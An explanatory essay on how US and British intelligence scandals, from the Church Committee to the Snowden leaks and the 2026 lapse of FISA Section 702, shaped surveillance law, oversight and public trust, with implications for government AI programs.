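# How intelligence agency scandals shaped the legitimacy and oversight of government AI

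## What the agencies did, how it became known, and what legitimacy means

Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intercepted messages, pick out objects in aerial video and forecast crime. A "state AI program" is any use of AI by one of these bodies to collect, analyse or act on information. Many of the checks on such programs in the United States and Britain are older than the technology. Legislators, judges and officials set them up for wiretaps and databases, often in response to a scandal.

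Two intelligence scandals matter most here. In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee exposed decades of government spying on Americans. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about the work of the NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, and its British counterpart, GCHQ. Later disputes over police software that forecasts crime, and over Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, raised some of the same complaints.

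### The Church Committee and the settlement of 1978

The first scandal became public in stages. In 1973 the Senate's Watergate inquiry found that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable operations at home, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote in the New York Times that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on antiwar activists for more than a decade, in violation of its charter. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to open an inquiry, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents. President Gerald Ford had promised to cooperate. Some papers came late, but the staff obtained internal records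 that had never been public, including the "Family Jewels", the CIA's own account of its misdeeds.

The committee's staff researched COINTELPRO, a long-running Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) program to disrupt and discredit groups that the Bureau considered a threat to the social order. Its targets included Martin Luther King Jr., the movement against the Vietnam War and some elected officials. Investigators also uncovered two NSA projects, SHAMROCK and MINARET, which monitored wire communications into and out of the United States and passed some of the data to other agencies. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that agencies had investigated many Americans who were not suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected information on personal and political activities "irrelevant to any legitimate governmental interest".

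According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the committee traced the abuses from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to the early 1970s. It blamed a failure to apply the Constitution's checks and balances to secret agencies, rather than any one party, administration or man. Most of its 96 recommendations should be read as following from that diagnosis, which implied a need for new institutions more than for dismissals. The Republican vice-chairman, John Tower, accepted that there had been excesses and that Congress and the courts needed a larger role, but he warned against restraining the president unnecessarily. Other critics said that congressional inquiries damaged the agencies' security and credibility.

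The settlement had two main parts. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee intelligence, and the House set up its own the following year. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to obtain warrants for national-security wiretaps from a new court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court hears applications in secret. Under the original scheme, the government has to show probable cause that the person it wants to wiretap is an agent of a foreign power, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. The executive branch also wrote new guidelines for itself, but some of these were less durable, and a later president revoked one executive order on intelligence in 1981.

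Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes the change as a shift from routine, illegal surveillance of citizens to legal surveillance in exceptional cases. That is a fair account of what Congress intended, but events after 2001 make it harder to accept as an account of what lasted.

### From secret orders to court orders

In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect the contents of certain international communications without orders from the FISA court. The agency could also collect metadata in bulk without court orders. Metadata shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said, and bulk collection gathers it on many people at once, most of whom are not suspected of anything. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) describes this history.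 It comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US body with access to classified information that reviews counterterrorism programs. According to the report, key members of Congress and the FISA court's presiding judge received briefings on the program, so it continued with the knowledge of some of the overseers created in the 1970s.

The government then moved the parts of the program under legal authority one by one. The FISA court approved bulk collection of email metadata in July 2004 and of phone records in May 2006. The government brought the interception of content before the court in January 2007, after the New York Times had exposed it. Congress passed a statute for it that year and a more lasting one in 2008. By the time Snowden copied his documents, judges had approved the main American programs described in them. In the 1970s, by contrast, the Church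 Committee had found agencies working without effective checks.

### The phone records

The first story, published on 5 June 2013, reported a secret order from the FISA court to Verizon, one of the largest US telephone companies. Every day for three months, the company had to give the NSA records of all calls in its systems within the United States or between the United States and abroad. The records included numbers, times and durations but not the conversations themselves. The order also forbade Verizon to reveal the order's existence. The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US* reprints the story with those that followed.

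The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) later explained how the NSA used such records. The agency put them in a central database and kept them for five years. An analyst searched it by starting from one telephone number, the "seed", but one of 22 designated NSA officials first had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. The search then returned every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third). If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single seed would lead to 100 numbers at the first hop, 10,000 at the second, and a million at the third.

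Whether any of this was lawful is a separate matter from whether a court had approved it. The statute in question, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. In August 2013 the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata under Section 215* (2013) defended the program on that basis. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the defence on four grounds:

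- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nobody could call the whole nation's calls "relevant" to an investigation without emptying the word of meaning.
- The companies had to supply new records each day as calls took place, and the statute gave no footing for that.
- The statute allowed the FBI to obtain records, and did not authorise the NSA to collect anything.

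The Board saw no evidence of bad faith. In its view, officials had sincerely pursued terrorists under court supervision, but Congress had never authorised the program they used.

### What Section 702 allowed

The second story, a day later, was about PRISM, a program for obtaining emails, chats and files from American internet companies. Its legal basis was Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008 and which lapsed in June 2026. Section 702 let the government compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each person. The government could not target a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident or almost any US corporation) or anyone in the United States.

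The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board described the procedure. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certified the categories of foreign intelligence they wanted, such as information on international terrorism. The FISA court reviewed those certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data. NSA analysts chose the targets, and the court never saw a list of them. An analyst had to reasonably believe that the person was a foreigner abroad and expect that surveillance would yield intelligence in a certified category, but nobody had to show probable cause. The government then sent a company a "selector", such as an email address or telephone number. Keywords did not qualify, so the NSA could not ask for every message containing the word "bomb". Analysts chose targets individually, but the government still estimated that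 there were 89,138 in 2013.

Collection took two forms. Under PRISM, the company that ran an email account handed over messages to and from it. Under "upstream" collection, the NSA took communications in transit, with the compelled help of the firms that run the internet's backbone. Upstream collection could also pick up messages that mentioned a target's address, even when neither the sender nor the recipient was a target. As of mid-2011, PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications the NSA acquired under Section 702.

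The Guardian first reported, from an internal NSA slide presentation, that PRISM gave the agency direct access to the servers of Google, Facebook, Apple and others. The companies denied knowing of any such program. The Board later described a more limited arrangement, in which the government sent selectors to companies, which were legally compelled to return the matching data. PRISM did collect data on a large scale, but analysts could not search the companies' servers at will.

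Section 702 surveillance also collected messages from Americans who corresponded with its foreign targets. The law forbade "reverse targeting", which the Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence* describes as targeting a foreigner when the real interest is the American at the other end. If the interest in the foreigner was genuine, the government could keep the American's messages, subject to rules, and search for them later. A search using an American's name, number or address is called a US-person query. In August 2013 the Guardian reported that a 2011 rule change had opened the NSA's Section 702 data to these queries, though according to the leaked document, analysts had to wait until the agency had an oversight process. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, called this a "backdoor search". The government could not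 say how many Americans' messages it held.

### British bulk interception

On 21 June 2013 the Guardian reported that GCHQ was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry internet traffic in and out of Britain, in an operation called Tempora. The agency could store the data for up to 30 days, according to HuffPost UK's *GCHQ Secretly Accessed Fibre-Optic Cables For Phone And Internet Spying*, and it insisted it was "scrupulous" about the law. Rappler, citing the Guardian's documents, reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables, was processing at least 46 of them at a time, and was handling 600 million "telephone events" a day. According to other Snowden documents, which The Intercept (2015) published, GCHQ was storing about 50 billion records of online metadata a day in 2012.

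The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) described three stages in GCHQ's interception. GCHQ chose which links, or "bearers", to tap, filtered their traffic, and decided which of the collected messages a person should read. At the last stage, automated searches combined complex criteria to find the messages most likely to matter, and analysts opened only a tiny percentage of what the agency had collected. The committee concluded that this was not blanket interception, but a writer at Just Security found that conclusion problematic. GCHQ could in theory reach only a small percentage of some 100,000 bearers, and in practice tapped fewer, but a small share of so much traffic may still involve a great many people.

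Much of the disagreement is about when an intrusion happens. Bulk interception intrudes on very many people if it is enough for a machine to copy and score a message, but on few if a human being has to read it. AI makes this question harder to set aside, because software can take over more of the judgment about which messages matter.

### Lawful, accepted, or both

A legitimate power is a rightful one, which can mean either that law and good reasons justify it or that the people subject to it accept it. Lawyers tend to argue about justification and pollsters measure acceptance, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

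PRISM was lawful but not widely accepted once it became known. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the statute clearly authorised it and that the core of Section 702 was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Board thought some features, including queries about Americans, came close to being unreasonable. When the program became public, senior technology executives said they would never have taken part in such a program, and Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union called it shocking that the NSA, a part of the military, would ask for such access to civilian communications. Some of that anger was about the "direct access" claim, which overstated the program, but Wyden's objection to searches for Americans did not depend on that claim. The phone-records program was in a worse position because it angered the public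 and, on the Board's reading, also lacked a statutory basis.

Secrecy complicates the second sense, because people cannot accept a program they have never heard of. President Barack Obama argued that members of Congress could accept such programs on the public's behalf because voters had elected them and they were fully briefed. Some members disagreed. In reporting republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, Senator Christopher Coons says that the Senate did not know how well the safeguards worked. Wyden and his colleague Mark Udall had warned for about two years that the government's secret interpretation of the law differed from what Americans thought it allowed, but classification rules barred them from naming the programs. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No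 sir," Clapper replied. His answer was false, and those who knew this were not allowed to correct it, which makes the argument that Congress could consent for the public a weak one.

### What counts as oversight

Oversight means checks on a program by people outside its chain of command. It can come before the program acts (approval), while it acts (monitoring) or afterwards (review). The 22 NSA officials who cleared seed numbers were not overseers in this sense, because they worked for the agency that wanted the search. Under Section 702, the FISA court's yearly ruling was approval, the reports of rule-breaking that the government had to file with the court were a form of monitoring, and the PCLOB's study was review.

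In May 2011, the government told the FISA court that the NSA's upstream collection reached further than it had previously represented. The court demanded answers, and the NSA examined a statistical sample of what it had collected. Judge John Bates then held that parts of the agency's handling rules violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and ordered the government to fix them or stop. The government changed the rules and eventually deleted the older upstream data. The court could force changes, but it had approved the collection based on a mistaken description and learned of the mistake from the government.

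### Why police and military AI belong in the same account

A system that forecasts burglaries or finds vehicles in drone video can raise the same problems as the surveillance programs, even though it does not intercept anyone's email. The most obvious problem is secrecy. Intelligence agencies can classify a program and bar a senator from discussing it. A city police department has no such power, but residents may still not know what software it has bought, and they cannot object to software they do not know about.

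Another is the reuse of data. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warned of "mission creep" when a government holds personal information on a massive scale, and the queries about Americans show how it can happen. The NSA collected messages to watch foreigners, and a later rule let analysts search them for citizens. Predictive policing takes records that officers made to document incidents and uses them to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Military image analysis fits the pattern more loosely, but video that crews gathered for people to watch can also become material for training software.

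Police departments and the Pentagon adopted AI before legislatures had written rules for it, much as the NSA had done with telephone metadata. The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in late 2001 and had no court order for it until May 2006. The first judicial opinion explaining why the program was legal is dated 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after the Guardian revealed the program.

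## How a disclosure becomes a law

After the leaks of June 2013, the American and British governments went through roughly the same steps before the law changed. Officials admitted that a program existed, released some documents about it and asked outsiders to investigate. Someone then drafted a bill, and the expiry date of an older law forced a vote. The process took two years in the United States and almost three and a half in Britain, which left plenty of time for the reforms to be narrowed.

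### Confirmation and inquiry in the United States

On 6 June 2013, a day after the Guardian published the order to Verizon, James Clapper acknowledged the phone-records program and ordered the release of some information about it. The acknowledgment mattered most in court. Four months earlier the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so once the order was public it could show that the NSA was collecting its records. A federal appeals court heard its case and ruled in May 2015 that the program was illegal.

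The inquiry began on 27 August 2013, when President Obama announced a review group of five, including a former deputy director of the CIA and a former White House counterterrorism chief. In December, the group's report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), made 46 recommendations. In 2012 the NSA had searched its database of phone records for 288 seed numbers, which led to 12 tips to the FBI. The group concluded that the program's contribution "was not essential to preventing attacks", and that the government could have obtained the same information in time with ordinary orders for particular records. It advised Congress to end the government's storage of phone records and leave them with the phone companies or another private body.

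The group also described serious failures that the program's overseers had known about for years. The overseers had corrected them in private and left the program in place. In early 2009 the FISA court learned that the NSA had been checking all incoming phone records against an "alert list" for two and a half years. Almost 90 percent of the numbers on the list did not meet the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had violated the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He required the agency to get the court's approval for each search until September 2009, when he was satisfied that it had fixed the causes. The congressional intelligence committees received regular briefings on the program, and by late 2013 fifteen judges had approved it in 36 decisions.

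### What the president changed alone

On 17 January 2014 Obama gave a speech on surveillance and issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, a set of rules for signals intelligence, which means intelligence from intercepted communications. Machtiger (2021), in *Fixing PPD-28*, calls both the speech and the directive unprecedented. The Obama administration's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014) defined bulk collection as gathering large quantities of data without "discriminants", such as a particular person's number or a search term. It stated that the United States had to collect in bulk in some circumstances, and then restricted what agencies could do with the results. They could use bulk data against six kinds of threat:

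- espionage and other hostile acts by foreign powers
- terrorism
- weapons of mass destruction
- cyberattacks
- threats to American or allied forces
- transnational crime connected with any of these

Agencies could not use the data to suppress dissent or to help American companies compete. The directive also gave foreigners some of the protection Americans already had. An agency had to delete a foreigner's personal information after five years unless it had found a reason to keep it or the director of national intelligence decided that national security required keeping it longer.

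These rules limited bulk collection and wrote it into official policy, but did not end it. The six purposes governed how agencies used data after collecting it, and they did not cover data gathered temporarily in bulk to pick out specific targets. A later president could also rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, and Joe Biden replaced most of it in 2022.

Obama narrowed the phone-records program in the same way. Analysts had to stop at two hops from the seed number instead of three, and the FISA court had to approve each search beforehand. A year later, *How the NSA Spying Programs Have Changed Since Snowden* (Childress, 2015) reported that the NSA was still collecting and storing the records, although the PCLOB had pointed out that the president could stop this at any time without Congress. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, saw "a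 lot of developments without a whole lot of movement". Mark Rumold of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the largest change was in how much the government published.

### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress acted when Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the claimed basis for the phone-records program, reached its expiry date of 1 June 2015. Congress had set that date in 2011, according to the Republican Study Committee's *Legislative Bulletin HR 2048 USA FREEDOM Act of 2015* (2015), two years before Snowden's disclosures. The House had passed an earlier version of the USA FREEDOM Act in May 2014, but that November it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate.

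The sponsors tried again in 2015 with a bill that many civil liberties groups, the intelligence agencies and the White House supported. The House passed it 338 to 88 about a week after the appeals court's ruling, and the Senate passed it 67 to 32 on 2 June, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. Section 215 in its broad form and two other powers had already expired on 1 June, and Congress revived them a day later with new limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2016) records.

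The Act prohibited bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept their own records, and the government had to ask them for those connected with a specific term, such as a phone number. It could no longer demand everything from one company or area code, PBS explained. The FISA court had to publish its significant opinions, or the government had to publish summaries. Companies could report more about the demands they received, and the court gained a panel of outside experts to consult. Along with Section 215, the Act revived the FBI's roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and a power against "lone wolf" suspects that the FBI had never used.

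The law allowed 180 days for the ban to take effect, and the FISA court let the bulk program resume in the meantime, according to the Department of Justice. On 29 November 2015, almost two and a half years after the first story, the NSA stopped collecting and its analysts lost access to the old records. The Act ended the government's bulk store of domestic call records and wrote a narrower substitute into law, but it left PRISM and upstream collection largely as they were.

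In *The Snowden Effect, Six Years On*, Eddington (2019) argues that even the phone-records reform failed, because the government went on to collect three times as much American phone data as before the law. The official figures do not support that comparison, because the rise they show, from about 151 million records in 2016 to 534 million in 2017, happened after the Act took effect. Eddington's stronger point is that in 2019 the NSA itself recommended abandoning the new system as too cumbersome to be worth the effort, although it had once told the FISA court that access to all call records was "vital". The legal authority for the system expired in March 2020 and was not renewed.

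### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

The British government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, so confirmation came piecemeal, through lawsuits and inquiries. Privacy International, Liberty and other campaign groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases against the intelligence agencies. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled against the agencies for the first time. It held that GCHQ's arrangements for receiving material from the NSA's PRISM and upstream programs had breached human rights law because the rules for handling that material were secret. But the government had disclosed a summary of the rules during the case, and the tribunal found that this made the arrangements lawful from then on, so GCHQ did not have to stop using them.

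Three inquiries reported in 2015. The Intelligence and Security Committee and a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, both wanted a single new statute, although the committee had rejected the charge of blanket interception. The third inquiry was led by David Anderson, a barrister who served as the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. *A Question of Trust*, his report, called the existing tangle of powers "undemocratic, unnecessary and – in the long run – intolerable".

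In November 2015 the home secretary, Theresa May, published a draft bill and disclosed that the agencies had been collecting communications records in bulk under a 1984 telecommunications law. That law gave ministers a vague power to issue directions and did not mention bulk data. The bill became law a year later as the Investigatory Powers Act. It gave an explicit legal basis to bulk interception, the bulk acquisition of communications records, bulk hacking of devices, and the holding of large datasets mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. It also added the "double lock", which requires a senior judge to approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect.

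The British Act kept all of the major bulk practices, wrote them into law, and limited them by requiring a judge's approval. It also gave the government a new power to make internet companies keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer connects to.

### Alarms, shocks and legalisation

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered the best-known explanation of why legislators wait for trouble. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, inspections and reports. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to detect violations and seek a remedy, and steps in when someone complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms, because patrols use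 up time on violations that bother no voter, while a member who answers a complaint earns the gratitude of the person who made it.

Secret programs fit this theory badly, because an alarm needs people who know that an agency has affected them. Snowden raised an alarm, but he broke the law to do it, and Congress had designed no such channel. The patrols were operating, however. The NSA reported to the FISA court about every 30 days, and Walton's intervention in 2009 was a case of a patrol finding a problem. Such patrols were good at catching breaches of the rules but did not help settle whether the rules allowed too much. Some of the less noticed parts of the 2015 Act make most sense as an attempt to install alarms, since published opinions and company reports give outsiders grounds for complaint.

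Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked on the Church Committee's staff, proposes a "shock theory" of oversight. Overseers monitor agencies without much energy for years, until a large scandal or failure sets off intense inquiry and reform. They stay vigilant for a while and then drift back to routine. The periods after 1974 and after 2013 both begin as the theory predicts. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), 2013 was probably the last time surveillance powers were a mainstream topic in the United States. In Britain, Parliament next made major changes to the Investigatory Powers Act in 2024, some of which loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. But the theory explains attention better than results. The NSA ended its bulk collection of email metadata in 2011, in a quiet period, because it produced too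 little for its cost, as Clarke and colleagues note. The successor to the phone-records program also ended quietly.

*Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox* (2017), by the French researcher Félix Tréguer, gives the most pessimistic account. It examines France, where Parliament passed a sweeping intelligence law in 2015, after the January attacks in Paris. Snowden's leaks had exposed a gap between what the law allowed and what the agencies did, which left governments open to lawsuits. The surest protection was a statute that authorised the practice. The paradox is that protest against mass surveillance helped to produce detailed laws permitting it.

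Britain fits the paradox almost perfectly. The tribunal objected to secrecy rather than scale, and the government fixed the problem by publishing the rules. The American record is mixed. The paradox does not predict the end of the phone-records program, but it fits an earlier episode very well. After the press exposed President Bush's secret interception program, the program went before the FISA court. In May 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court insisted on judging each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 the following year. Neither required a judge to approve individual targets, so exposure had led to a wider power than the court had been willing to grant.

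A sceptic could argue that the leaks had little to do with these laws, because some were coming anyway. The British government published a draft surveillance bill in 2012, and the deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, blocked it in April 2013, before the first leak. A year later the European Union's highest court struck down the rules behind British data retention. Parliament passed an emergency replacement that expired at the end of 2016, so ministers needed a new statute by then. In the United States, Congress was already due to vote on Section 215.

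The objection is right about the laws' timing but much weaker on their content. The British draft of 2012 dealt with communications records, but it did not set out the agencies' bulk powers or require a judge to approve ministers' warrants. Congress had extended the expiring Patriot Act powers several times since 2005 with only slight changes, including after its intelligence committees had been briefed on the phone records. Without the leak, it would most likely have extended them again in 2015.

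### The sunset clause as a lever

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. To end a permanent surveillance law, its critics have to win votes in both chambers and get the president's signature. A sunset clause shifts the burden to the law's defenders, who have to find the votes to keep it. A minority that can block the renewal can then ask for concessions in return for letting it pass.

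Section 702 has had an expiration date since 2008, and Congress has set a new one with each renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has amended the law mainly during these renewals. The April 2024 renewal made 56 changes, by CyberScoop's count, and extended the law for only two years. Some of the changes were restrictions, including a permanent ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target and tighter rules for the FBI's US-person queries.

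Supporters of the program could also bargain at the deadline, and other changes expanded it. Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. It also extended the duty to help from communications companies to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions for homes, restaurants and similar places.

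The next deadline was 20 April 2026. Republican defections defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension that month, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. On 30 April, both chambers agreed to another 45-day extension, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Senator Ron Wyden used even that short extension to win a concession, according to *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* by POGO, a group that monitors government misconduct. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to declassify, within 15 days, a March 2026 FISA court opinion that reportedly described improper searches for Americans' information. The administration missed the deadline, so the power to force a vote may not be enough to make an administration release a document.

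### The lapse of June 2026

By early June a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte, a housing official, had a reputation for using his post against the president's perceived enemies. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was in line for the job. A Senate motion failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

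On 11 June the House rejected a short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218, with seven Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a strong supporter of the program, said giving Pulte access to it was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since 2008.

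No new leak on the scale of 2013 came before this vote. Years of argument over privacy had made the majority fragile, and a dispute over an appointment, which would affect who controlled the data, broke it. This does not fit well with a simple theory that shocks drive changes in surveillance law. Because the law had a sunset clause, an ordinary dispute over an appointment became a decision about the law itself.

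Collection did not stop. The FISA court had approved the program for another year in March, and under the 2008 law existing orders remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Himes warned that nobody had tested this arrangement in court, but there is a close precedent from 2008, when the FISA court held that companies still had to obey orders issued before the temporary 2007 law expired. Companies also keep their protection from lawsuits, and those that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. A government that obtains its yearly approval shortly before the law expires can therefore keep collecting for most of a year afterward.

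Unless Congress acts, after March the government will generally have to return to the 1978 scheme, which requires a separate court order and probable cause for each target. There were 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, about four times as many as in 2013, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court could hardly process that many applications, and many targets would probably fail the probable cause test. Just before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order covering the gap. Such an order would rest on the president's authority, as the secret program of 2001 had.

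The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties want to renew it before then. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That would shift leverage to the renewal's supporters, because anyone who wanted to stop it would have to hold up the defence bill as well. Himes has explained the haste by saying he expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until the new year.

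For the same reason, opponents would rather wait. Wyden told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The EFF joined more than 25 other groups in asking Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, and *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026) sets out its case. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702, and it was still unclear whether the final defence bill would include the renewal.

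## What the scandals did to public trust

Snowden's disclosures changed American opinion of surveillance less than the 2015 reforms might suggest. In the first week most people still accepted the phone-records program, but by January 2014 a narrow majority disapproved of the government's data collection. Researchers who studied what people read and searched for online found clearer signs of caution, but they disagree about how strong the effect was and whether it lasted.

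### Polls in the first seven months

The Pew Research Center polled 1,004 American adults between 6 and 9 June 2013, while the first stories were still appearing. Its report, *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013), found that 56 percent thought the NSA's tracking of millions of Americans' phone records was an acceptable way to fight terrorism. Talking Points Memo's *56 Percent Of Americans Say Phone Tracking Is Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* reported that 41 percent found it unacceptable and that 62 percent put investigating terrorist threats ahead of protecting privacy. People were more evenly divided over the monitoring of email and other online activity, but Pew Research Center (2013) found those views largely unchanged since 2002.

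A week later, between 12 and 16 June, Pew Research Center (2013) asked whether people approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts. Forty-eight percent approved and 47 percent disapproved. Much of the apparent eight-point fall from the earlier poll probably came from the wording. The earlier question asked only whether collecting phone records was acceptable, while the later one asked for approval and added internet data, which people already liked less. A poll of 1,000 people also has a sampling error of about three points either way.

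Questions about approval are a better guide to change over time. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) cites two later Pew polls, in which disapproval was 44 percent in July 2013 and 53 percent in January 2014. The January figure was about six points higher than June's, a real but moderate increase. But these questions measured opinion of a program, and a person can dislike a program and still trust the agency that runs it.

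Some of the early support came from a belief that the programs worked. In the mid-June poll, 53 percent thought the data collection had helped to prevent terrorist attacks. Six months later, the president's own review group found little evidence that collecting phone records had done so.

### What people said they changed

Pew surveyed 475 adults on the subject again between November 2014 and January 2015. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney summarises the survey in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), along with other research on "chilling effects", in which people avoid lawful activities because they fear surveillance or punishment. About 87 percent of respondents had heard of the programs, and 34 percent of those who had heard of them had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, such as changing their privacy settings or avoiding certain words online.

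Far fewer people reported a large change in their habits. A quarter of those who knew about the programs said they had changed how they used some technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", according to Pew Research Center (2015). The figure was 18 percent for email and 17 percent for search engines.

Writers reported similar caution. In October 2013 the writers' organisation PEN American Center surveyed 520 American writers, and Penney reports that 28 percent had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. In the same survey, 24 percent had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. However, the writers who answered may have been unusually worried, and PEN was not neutral on surveillance. It later joined a lawsuit against the NSA, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

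The British research that Penney cites is mostly interviews and focus groups with journalists and activists. In one study, every journalist interviewed believed that mass surveillance would deter confidential sources. Such interviews can show how surveillance affects a reporter's work, but they cannot measure how many Britons lost trust in GCHQ. In Germany, mistrust of data processing by government and companies rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013. But much besides the leaks happened in those two years, and the figure combines mistrust of government with mistrust of companies.

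### Visits to Wikipedia

People may exaggerate their caution in surveys, so Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, also looked at what they did. He studied monthly visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. He took the topics, which ranged from "dirty bomb" to "Pakistan" and "pirates", from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He also asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of the topics were only mildly sensitive.

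Average monthly visits to the articles fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of about 19 percent. A simple average ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after:

views = a + b × (month) + c × (after June 2013) + d × (months since June 2013) + error

In this equation, a is the starting level, b is the monthly growth before the leaks, c is the sudden change in June 2013, and d is the change in monthly growth from then on. If the leaks frightened readers but the effect then faded, c would be negative and d positive. If the effect lasted, d would be zero or negative.

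Penney found an immediate drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May, and no significant change in the trend. But the article on Hamas distorted these figures. It drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month, but more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 percent, and growth of 41,421 views a month turned into a decline of 26,092. The evidence for a lasting downward trend therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney had good reason to exclude it, because a surge in the second-to-last month pushes the later trend upward.

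Visits to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 percent in June 2013. Subtracting this leaves a drop of roughly 10 percent for the terrorism articles. Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive of them with other groups of articles:

- The terrorism articles fell by 26 percent.
- Articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by 2 percent.
- Articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19 percent.

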